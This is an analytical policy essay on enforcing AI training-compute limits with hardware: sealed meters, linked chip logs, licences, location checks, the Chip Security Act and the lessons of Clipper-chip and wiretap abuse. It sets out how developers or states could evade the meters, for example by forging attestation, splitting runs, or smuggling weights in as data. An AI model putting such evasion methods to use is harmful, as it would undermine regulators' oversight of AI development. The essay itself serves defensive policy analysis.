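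An enclosure around both processors keeps the owner from rewiring them. It could contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes when someone cuts it. For checking past use, Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, meaning one that shows an inspector traces of interference. An enclosure that has to guarantee future behaviour must also disable the chip before an attacker gets through. Hardware can therefore support a domestic reporting duty much more easily than a cap, because reporting needs no self-destruct mechanism. The owner could also install software updates voluntarily, since each signed statement would show which version had produced it.

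Sealing chips inside a working data centre is still difficult. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the enclosure. Chips also fail. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. If technicians opened an enclosure for each faulty part, inspectors would struggle to tell repairs from tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside each enclosure so it can keep working after a few failures.

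### Counting across many chips

A simple running total fails when chips work together. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. B would report a total of 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 between them. Petrie and Aarne avoid the error by keeping a separate entry for each chip:

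1. The operator switches every chip off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. Each guarantee processor creates a new identity number for the session and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever a chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists every chip that could have contributed and that chip's count.
4. The receiving processor adds any chip missing from its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

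In the example, A's log ends with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total however often the chips exchange results. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips usually send each other. The developer can include a signed copy of the log when exporting a model.

The method also has to deal with imported data, because a developer could stop a run, save the half-trained weights and bring them into a "new" run disguised as training data. The guarantee processor therefore records a hash of everything that enters, and either an auditor confirms what the data are or the system delays their use. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if each run had to stop at 10^26 FLOP and imported data could not be used for three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting.

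The auditor could check a random sample of the data instead of reading all of it. A trillion-parameter model that reaches 10^26 FLOP processes about 17 trillion tokens, or 68 terabytes of text at four bytes each. Weights hidden in that text would take up two terabytes, nearly 3 per cent of the total. An auditor who examined 100 randomly chosen pieces would miss them about 5 per cent of the time, provided that weights are recognisable when seen.

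The log's total would differ from the legal total in Europe. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, including samples that are later discarded. A chip that produced only discarded samples would send nothing, so it would never enter the log. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this possible exception. The log would also include the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learned from. The Commission excludes that training, so the developer's own records would have to show which entries to remove. If lawmakers adopted Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to regulate students of large teachers, the log would provide the evidence needed for such a rule.

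### Licences and limits

To license a chip, an authority signs a random number produced by the chip, together with a permitted amount of work. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits and adds the work to its allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the chip stops when none remains. The random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because somebody can carry the licence to it.

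Ansari describes a design by James Petrie, one of flexHEG's designers, that would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to halt part of its essential circuitry. Each block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up to 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that the blocks will need more transistors once designers add defences against physical attack. A RAND proposal would instead slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its performance. Intel already sells processors on a similar commercial model, with features that customers pay to unlock.

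A shorter licence lets the authority intervene sooner. A cluster of 37,000 H100s would perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so a monthly licence would let it pass a cap of 10^25 before the authority could react. In a week it would perform about 8 × 10^24, which is below the cap. But shorter licences mean more paperwork and a greater chance that a missed renewal stops legitimate work. A plain licence also covers every job on the cluster, so withholding it from a company suspected of hiding a training run would stop its customer services too.

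Chips could instead limit how many others they connect to. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the manufacturer joins a fixed group of chips that can exchange data quickly only with one another. In the other, each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and limits their number to a maximum that a regulator can change. A failed chip is difficult to replace in a fixed group, and both versions become less effective as developers learn to train across slow connections.

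### Devices outside the chip

A regulator could also attach devices to chips that companies already own. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place is the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and operators can replace them without replacing the AI chips. A monitoring card could record which servers exchanged data and might also read part of the chips' memory.

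Network cards do not record traffic on the faster private links within a rack, but a run at either threshold is too large to be practical on one rack. A rack of 72 newer chips, at the speed assumed earlier, would need about five years to perform 10^25 FLOP. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would have to use several racks, which communicate over the network. The cards' records would show which chips worked together and for how long, which a meter alone does not. The regulator could combine these records with chip-hours to calculate an upper bound on the operations in each run, though not an exact count.

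Large cloud companies have their own network hardware, which would be costly to replace. An owner might also feed the card a false copy of the chip's memory. In the version Petrie and Aarne examined, Nvidia's protected mode blocked outside devices from reading memory directly, so a regulator that wanted both attestation and an outside monitor would have needed Nvidia to change this.

### What the hardware has to withstand

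In their "Domestic Oversight" threat model, Petrie and Aarne assume that a company will evade the rules only if it expects to escape detection. It can trust only a few employees with the scheme because of the risk of whistleblowers. If inspectors check chips at random, the company must tamper in ways they cannot see, or limit itself to a few devices it could plausibly report as lost. It would probably look for a firmware flaw it could later call an accident, exploit ambiguous rules, or quietly connect clusters it had declared separate.

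In the treaty model, the opponent is a state. It could assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the devices, and it could plant a weakness in them by helping to design or manufacture them. If it openly abandoned the treaty, it could employ thousands of experts and would no longer care about leaving traces. A domestic company faces prosecution if inspectors find a broken seal, so a seal that would be useless against such a state can still deter a company.

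The contrast is less sharp for companies that design their own AI chips, as Google does. A domestic meter might have to go into a chip that the regulated company designs, and Petrie and Aarne's domestic model does not list sabotage at the design stage. For such companies, the regulator would need some of the protections meant for treaties, such as an open meter design and outside examination of finished chips.

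Random inspection works well against large-scale tampering. Suppose a company with 20,000 H100s had to alter 3,700 of them to hide a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who examined 20 at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of missing every altered chip. But O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack in which a few compromised devices pass training updates between supposedly separate clusters. If 40 altered devices were enough for this attack, the inspector would have to examine about 1,100 for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

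Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial companies mostly attack software, for example by changing poorly protected firmware or exploiting errors in how a chip checks its licence. Well-funded groups outside government can also disturb a chip's voltage or infer its secrets from its power use. States can cut into chips and edit individual circuits. Doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive, so the greater danger is a flaw planted in a whole production run. Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle stop the attacks he expects from companies.

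### Prototypes and known attacks

That expectation may be too favourable to companies that own their servers. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device made from ordinary parts for under $1,000 to record traffic between a server's processor and its memory. From the recordings, they extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports, and could then forge reports that looked genuine. They also undermined attestation for Nvidia's protected mode, which relies on the server's main processor.

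The attack requires physical access, and the makers of protected modes generally promise no defence against that. These modes let a customer rent a machine without trusting the company that operates it. An operator that used the attack to steal a customer's secrets would be committing a serious crime. A developer in its own data centre could make the same modification to its own property and would deceive only the regulator. Attestation is therefore more reliable for rented chips, where bills already exist, than for chips that a developer owns.

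Some attacks need no physical tools. Petrie and Aarne cite a flaw AMD disclosed in early 2025 that let someone with administrator rights load altered low-level code into its server processors. They also describe glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's voltage while the chip checks its firmware's signature, making the check wrongly succeed. Raspberry Pi, which makes a small processor with defences against glitching, held a public contest to extract a secret from it. In January 2025 it announced several winners, including one who had used a laser.

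Some small security processors have stronger enclosures. Four such devices on sale in April 2025 had the US government's highest rating for physical protection, and nobody had publicly broken them. But these processors produce far less heat than an AI chip, and Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures.

Complete systems are at a much earlier stage. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measured a chip's power use in fine detail from outside. In an April 2026 survey, Ansari found that nobody had manufactured the enclosed guarantee processor or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules they can check.

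### Which gaps hardware would close

The table shows how well each mechanism would address four weaknesses in records-based enforcement. "Sealed meter" means a protected count with flexHEG's linked logs, assumed to work as designed.

| Weakness | Existing counters | Attestation | Sealed meter | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the data centre | Do nothing, because the developer reads them | Narrows the gap for declared runs | Closes it for chips that have the meter | Narrows it if renewal requires an account of past use |
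| Insiders file a false report | Do nothing if insiders control the readings | Does nothing for a run that they never attest | Exposes deleted jobs and makes false labels harder | Does nothing by itself |
| The developer splits a run | Improve each provider's figures | Helps to link parts that the developer attests | Closes the gap if auditors check incoming data | Does nothing if each part has a valid licence |
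| Reports arrive late | Narrow the gap if a provider sends them weekly | Does nothing by itself | Narrows it if readings go out automatically | Limits how far an illegal run can go |

A sealed meter would add most in a developer's own data centre. The company described earlier, with 20,000 H100s, reported 25 million chip-hours of customer service, but its invoices accounted for only 16 million. The linked logs would show whether the other nine million went to thousands of small jobs or to several thousand chips that exchanged results for weeks. Serving customers seldom requires so many chips to work together, so a group that large would give an auditor reason to inspect the job even if it was mislabelled.

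Petrie and Aarne also want the guarantee processor to recognise gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. This check is still a research goal, and a company would try to disguise the procedure.

Linked logs are also the strongest answer to run splitting. Under the Seferis and Fist procedure, a regulator adds up a customer's jobs across providers, which fails if the jobs belong to companies with no visible connection. A log that accompanies the weights works regardless of the customer's name. If the second company's chips received a half-trained model with its log, the new total would include the earlier operations. If the model arrived without a log, the new log would show two terabytes of unexplained data. This works only if every part of the run uses chips with the feature.

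For late reports, hardware adds little that a shorter deadline wouldn't, unless the law sets a cap.

Ansari's domestic ratings partly agree with this comparison. He ranks workload attestation above on-chip metering, and metering above off-switches. He gives his middle grade to flexHEG records and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, and his lowest to remote disablement and limits on connections between chips. He finds that records suffice for domestic rules, but he still sees some use for hardware that produces evidence and very little for hardware that stops computation.

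His ranking of attestation above metering is less convincing when developers own their data centres. Attestation proves only what a company chooses to show, and the 2025 attack suggests that an owner could forge even that. He gives physical inspection only the middle grade, although inspectors can already enter these data centres and would still be needed to check the seals on the hardware.

### How long it would take

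Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the chips would need about four more years to spread widely enough. If the work began in December 2026, the mechanisms would be in wide use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years until the previous generation is no longer useful for the most advanced models. From the same start date, that total of 3.7 to 7.9 years would end between 2030 and 2034.

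Equipment added to existing chips could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne think a dedicated project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a network-card system in two to four years if the system proves easy to fit into data centres. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years of specialist work, not counting the work of combining them. In April 2025 they wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

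While the industry grows fast, new chips soon provide most of the total computing power. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if every new chip had a meter from a certain date, older chips would provide at most 19 per cent of the total after two years and 4 per cent after four. If growth slowed, older chips would keep a larger share for longer.

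But a small share of chips without meters can still be enough to break a rule with a fixed threshold. The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years applies to the most advanced models, which need more compute each year, while a threshold of 10^26 FLOP stays the same. If a country had two million H100s without meters and its companies scrapped 95 per cent of them, the remaining 100,000 could complete two simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or 27 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

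A government that required meters in new chips would therefore still need an inventory of old ones, along with sales records, site visits and job logs to show what they were doing. It could order large operators to fit old chips with monitoring network cards or retire them by a set date. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to hide a run would use the chips without meters, and the regulator would have no more evidence about those chips than it has now.

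## Sharing one hardware system among domestic rules, exports and treaties

Meters and sealed enclosures would be easier to justify if a government could use them for more than enforcing its own compute threshold. The nearest second use is export control, since the United States already wants to know where its advanced chips go. A treaty limiting AI training might one day need similar evidence. The benefit of shared hardware to a domestic rule depends on whether all three uses need the same information and must guard against the same kind of cheating.

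### Why enforcement is harder abroad

A domestic regulator can order a company to hand over its job logs and ask a court to punish a refusal. BIS, the American export-control agency, has no such power over a data-centre company in Malaysia. It can ask the Malaysian government for help or threaten to stop further sales. The threat works on a company that expects to buy more chips, but a company set up for a single purchase can ignore it.

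Many smugglers use companies of the second kind. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country usually imports the chips legally, then relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears, so investigators can't ask it for its records. Grunewald said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

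A case in Texas shows that smuggling can also begin inside the United States. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, Nvidia H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. More than $50 million in funding came from China. Prosecutors alleged that other members of the network bought chips through buyers who posed as the real customers, and that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, more than the 3,700 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP.

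American investigators could trace the payments and seize goods because the company and the warehouses were in the United States. When chips pass through another country, investigators depend on that country's authorities. Singapore, for example, charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips that went on to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

A foreign government may also be helping the buyer. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, has been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Commerce agents investigated the company for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which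 restricts exports to the companies it names, but the claims against Megaspeed remain allegations.

Under a treaty, the party suspected of cheating would be a state, which could order its utilities, customs officers and cloud companies to give matching false answers. Comparing one company's records with another's would therefore prove much less than it does under domestic regulation.

### How a location check works

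Lawmakers most often discuss a location check for exported chips. A server at a known place sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with its secret key and returns it. The server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a four-millisecond round trip must be within 400 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a Malaysian server.

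A fast reply from a chip rules out a distant location, but a slow one proves little because network congestion also causes delays. The location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and lets a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. Satellite positioning would not be a substitute, because its signals do not reach inside data centres and are easy to fake.

Transformer reports that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the company's processors already contain the key needed for the check, and that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out. One estimate put the time needed at six months, compared with two to three years for a major change to a chip's design.

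On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). At the time it covered more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips counted by Epoch AI. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

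Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a chip's location also does not show who is using it.

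Both limits make location checks much less useful to a domestic regulator, who usually knows where a large company's chips are and needs to know what they computed. A location check could help trace missing chips, such as the 5,000 in the earlier inventory example, but only if they were still connected to a network and responding.

### The Chip Security Act

The main bill on this subject in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. Besides imposing a duty, the first version, published by Rep. Huizenga's office as *Chip Security Act* (2025), offered an incentive by suggesting that chips with security mechanisms could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. A House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

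Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes the bills before Congress as requiring location trackers on some chips. The wording that Representative Bill Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill in June is looser. It lets the Commerce Department accept any of several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
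- regular statements by a reliable company, such as one with American headquarters, that it still controls all the chips
- timed signals from a trusted server
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could therefore carry out the act with auditors and paperwork. The June text also does not direct the department to require kill switches, to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip, or to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. Export law in this form would support software and inspections, but not a protected meter that a domestic regulator could share.

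The act was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved its inclusion in the defence bill, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and her sources said the chip measures had changed very little. Congress still had to release the final text and vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so enactment was likely, but the final wording could differ from the June version.

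If the June deadlines survive and the president signs the bill in December 2026, the department will have until December 2027 to issue its final rule, until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a commentary by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, notes that the bill's first version allowed only 180 days for the initial requirement. It also objects to the word "periodic", because a company that knows when an inspector is coming can bring chips back before the visit.

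The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mainly for ten more BIS staff. The domestic inspectorate in the earlier example is about the same size, so Congress could probably afford both. The estimate leaves out what chip companies would spend on any mechanism they had to build.

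Smugglers who pretend to buy chips for American use, as members of the Texas network allegedly did, never declare the export, so a mechanism added only to declared exports would miss their chips. Putting the mechanism in every chip would cover those chips too. Export enforcement is therefore a reason to include domestic chips, whatever the United States decides about compute thresholds.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

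A Chinese company can use restricted chips without importing them by renting them in a data centre abroad. The Commerce Department addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until January. According to the National Law Review (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or certain other countries.

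TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in its number format. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. The 2023 American reporting order covered domestic clusters only if they had at least about 101,000 H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need about 14 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. The new rule therefore covers much smaller users than any domestic threshold does, and it measures the capacity available to customers, regardless of how they use it.

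The rule relies on paperwork. Exporters must obtain records of the foreign data centre's customer checks, including who owns its customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre does not supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knows about the forbidden use. Capacity across linked data centres can count towards the 12 million TPP threshold, so splitting it among sites does not avoid the rule. A data centre that later starts serving a restricted customer needs permission even for chips it already has. American companies that use an exemption for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, must report each transaction monthly. Neither summary of the rule mentions a required chip feature.

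BIS has in effect found a substitute for the subpoena it lacks. Exporters want to keep selling and data centres want chips, so each has a reason to produce records. The weakness is that the foreign data centre checks the customers. If it accepts a front company as a genuine customer, the exporter's files will look complete. A location check would not expose the front company, because the chips would be where they should be.

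| Use | What the authority needs to know | Who might cheat | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic threshold | Total operations behind one model | A company that courts can punish | Job logs and outside records, perhaps with a meter |
| Chip exports | Which country each chip is in | Smugglers and shell companies | Location checks and surprise inspections |
| Remote access abroad | Who rents the chips, and how many | Foreign data centres and front companies | Customer and payment records |
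| Treaty limiting training | Whether any run in a country exceeds the limit | A state | Meters built to resist a state's specialists |

### The case for sharing

The strongest economic argument for sharing one system is that most of the cost of a chip feature goes into designing and testing it. Once Nvidia has developed a feature for exported chips, adding it to domestic ones should cost little. Nvidia appears to sell mostly the same hardware at home and abroad, apart from slower versions for China such as the H20. Its Fleet Intelligence runs on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which American data centres also use.

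Sharing a hardware system with export controls saves a domestic regulator money only if export rules require the same feature. Location software would cost the regulator almost nothing, but it is the least useful mechanism for enforcing a compute threshold. A protected meter would be more useful, but no export rule requires one, so a regulator that wanted meters soon would have to pay most of the development cost.

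Domestic use could also expose faults before a treaty depends on the hardware. Suppose a fault affects one chip in 100,000 each month. A year's trial on 1,000 chips would probably miss it, since the expected number of cases is 0.12. A year's use of a million chips would produce about 120 cases. Engineers would also learn how often repairs break seals and how inspectors should respond. Domestic use would reveal much less about deliberate attack, because a state might defeat a meter within weeks even if no company had dared to tamper with it for five years.

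The third advantage would be a single signed record that several regulators could use without seeing all of it. A technique called a hash tree makes this possible:

1. The chip writes separate entries for its latest location reply, its operation count and the fingerprint of its software.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry and computes a hash of the result.
3. It combines the three hashes into one final hash and signs it.
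4. The owner gives the signed hash to every regulator.
5. To answer the export agency, the owner reveals the location entry, its random number and the other two hashes.

The agency can then recompute the final hash and check the signature, which proves that the location entry belongs to the signed record. It learns nothing about the operation count or the software. Without the random number, the agency could hash the names of all 200 or so countries and see which one matched an entry that the owner wanted to keep private.

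A treaty body could receive only the facts it needs in the same way. The benefit is smaller for a domestic regulator, because an inspector who doubts a reported figure will ask for the job logs, and the company then has to reveal much of what the technique would have hidden.

Rehman makes the closest published argument for reusing export data under a treaty. The act allows Commerce to record the location and user of every exported chip, and Rehman wants this to be compulsory because the records could later help verify a treaty. This would need no new hardware in the chips. The arguments about cost and testing follow from how companies develop hardware, and no study has measured either benefit for AI chips.

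### What the Clipper chip showed

Domestic rules, export controls and treaties that relied on one hardware system would also share its weaknesses. The best-known attempt to put a government function into commercial chips is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators listen with legal authorisation.

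Each chip had its own secret key. The government split a copy of the key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office in the Treasury Department. With every call, the chip sent a block of data containing its identity number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Investigators with wiretap authorisation could collect both parts, recover the key for the call, and listen. The receiving chip decrypted a call only if the block carried a valid checksum, a short number meant to reveal whether someone had altered the block.

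In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the checksum was too short. At 16 bits it had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. On the prototype he tested, this took about 42 minutes on average. The other party's chip would then accept the call, but investigators would recover a useless key. Outside experts had reviewed the encryption method and found no fault in it, but the weakness was in the format of the message around it.

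Few people outside government bought Clipper telephones, and the programme had effectively ended by 1996. The chip was voluntary, other encryption was available, and foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones whose keys the US government held. Splitting the keys between two agencies did not reassure critics, because both agencies belonged to the executive branch.

Clipper let the government read private conversations, whereas a meter on an AI chip would report a number without letting anyone read a company's data. Blaze's attack is more relevant to a meter, because he kept Clipper's encryption and disabled the government's access. A developer with a metered chip would likewise want to keep the computing power and disable the meter. A licence that can stop a chip is closer to Clipper than a meter is, because an outsider holds a key that controls the owner's machine.

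### When others use the monitoring system

A monitoring function can be misused even when it works as designed, as has happened in telephone networks. Many countries require telephone companies to install equipment that lets police with legal authorisation listen to calls. In 2004 and 2005 unknown attackers used such functions to tap more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. The manufacturer, Ericsson, had included the functions in a software upgrade, but Vodafone Greece had not bought the program that normally controls them and records each tap. The attackers added their own software to the network's switches and used the functions without leaving that record. Ericsson found the software in early 2005 while investigating why some text messages had failed to arrive.

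In a more recent case, hackers whom American officials linked to the Chinese government broke into several US telephone companies. In November 2024, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had copied information that was subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. A system that the law required for police use had become a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

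Data from chip meters would be less sensitive than telephone calls, but it would still contain trade secrets that competitors want, and a national register of chip locations would help anyone planning a theft or an attack. A government agency might later use a system that legislators approved for counting training compute to look for customers it disliked. Fleet Intelligence already sends its readings to a service run by Nvidia, whose customers include companies that also design competing chips.

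In the Greek case, the harm came from a feature that the local operator did not use. Sharing one hardware system could create the same risk. If manufacturers put a licence mechanism in every chip to enforce export rules, a country with no licensing rule would still have it in its data centres, and an attacker who learned to trigger it could stop chips there too.

### The dispute over back doors in 2025

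On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden means of access) in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features and claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a back door.

Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. In a statement on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should not have kill switches or back doors, because hackers and hostile states could use them. He cited the Clipper chip as an example. China and Nvidia both had interests beyond security, since China was promoting its own chips and Nvidia opposed the Chip Security Act.

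Transformer points out that timed location checks require neither a kill switch nor a back door. A foreign buyer may still be unable to confirm that a chip has neither, because the firmware that answers the checks is closed and the manufacturer can change it. The buyer therefore has to trust both the manufacturer and the government that regulates it.

The commercial objection is that buyers will turn to other suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares the chip bills with a 1998 law that put American communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. The article also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

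The satellite case is good evidence that strict controls can help foreign competitors. Huawei's growth is much weaker evidence that tracking features would do so, because Washington had restricted sales to China and Beijing had discouraged purchases for other reasons. Nvidia's conduct also weakens the objection. An industry group it belongs to had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, yet Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use location software. These customers may have accepted it mainly because few other companies could supply comparable chips, and that could change.

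Foreign distrust also affects domestic rules outside the United States. If the European Union used meters to enforce its 10^25 threshold, most of the metered chips would come from American designers, who are subject to American law. European inspectors would depend on keys that a foreign company installed and a foreign government might be able to demand. The US government might also interrupt the system during a trade dispute, leaving the EU without the readings it uses to enforce its rule.

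### Open designs and shared keys

Designers can reduce these risks by publishing the meter's circuits and firmware so that buyers, rival governments and independent researchers can search for flaws. Publication also makes it harder to hide a second function, although a buyer would need to examine finished chips to confirm that they match the published design. Open review does not find every flaw, but it would have given outsiders an earlier chance to notice Clipper's short checksum.

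Several parties could share control of the keys that approve firmware updates. In a three-of-five arrangement, a chip accepts an update only if at least three of the five holders sign it. If each holder has an independent 2 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a given year, the chance that three keys are stolen in the same year is about 0.008 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single holder. This estimate does not hold if all five store their keys with the same equipment, because one flaw could expose them all.

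Who holds the signing keys matters as much as how many holders there are. Giving them to five American agencies would repeat the mistake of the Clipper chip, whose escrowed keys were all held by US agencies. Foreign buyers would find holders from several countries more credible, but any three holders could block an urgent repair by refusing to sign it. A treaty between two rivals might require signatures from both, which would let either one block an update.

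Separate keys would limit the damage further. If 20 million chips all trusted one update key, its theft would affect all of them. If each group of a million chips had its own key, a thief would have to steal 20 keys to affect them all, although a flaw in the common design would still affect every chip. Designers could also leave out functions that a given purpose does not need. A domestic reporting rule needs a meter that an inspector can read, but not a remote command that stops the chip. Leaving out that command answers most of the Clipper objection, though a treaty cap might need it.

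### Building for exports first

A government could develop hardware for exports and treaties first, and decide later whether to use it at home. Domestic regulators can rely on subpoenas, auditors and outside records in the meantime, but export officials often have no good substitute for a technical check. The government could also learn whether the meters work before risking a constitutional dispute over metering American companies.

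Domestic chips sold without the feature become legacy chips, so to keep the option open, manufacturers would have to build the feature in before any domestic law used it. Suppose a protected counter adds $20 to the price of each chip and a country's companies install two million chips a year. Over four years, the counters would cost $160 million. If having them ready for a strict cap were worth $2 billion, the spending would be worthwhile only if the chance of the government then adopting such a cap were above 8 per cent. If ready counters were worth $200 million, the chance would have to exceed 80 per cent.

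The Greek wiretaps are a reason to make the dormant feature as small as possible. A counter that inspectors can read only through a physical connection would be a much poorer target than a network service that can be activated remotely. Manufacturers could also include only a protected memory and a signing key, which current chips partly have, and supply the metering firmware if a legislature asked for it. This would be cheaper, but a company intending to hide a run could refuse or fake the update, so inspectors would have to confirm the installation.

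An export programme is also an uncertain basis for a domestic rule. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this might not last. Congress cared a great deal by December 2026, but a domestic regulator that relied on evidence from the programme could lose it the next time US policy changed. Even if the programme continued, the June text of the Chip Security Act would give the regulator only a chip's approximate location, and the regulator would still need its existing records to count operations.
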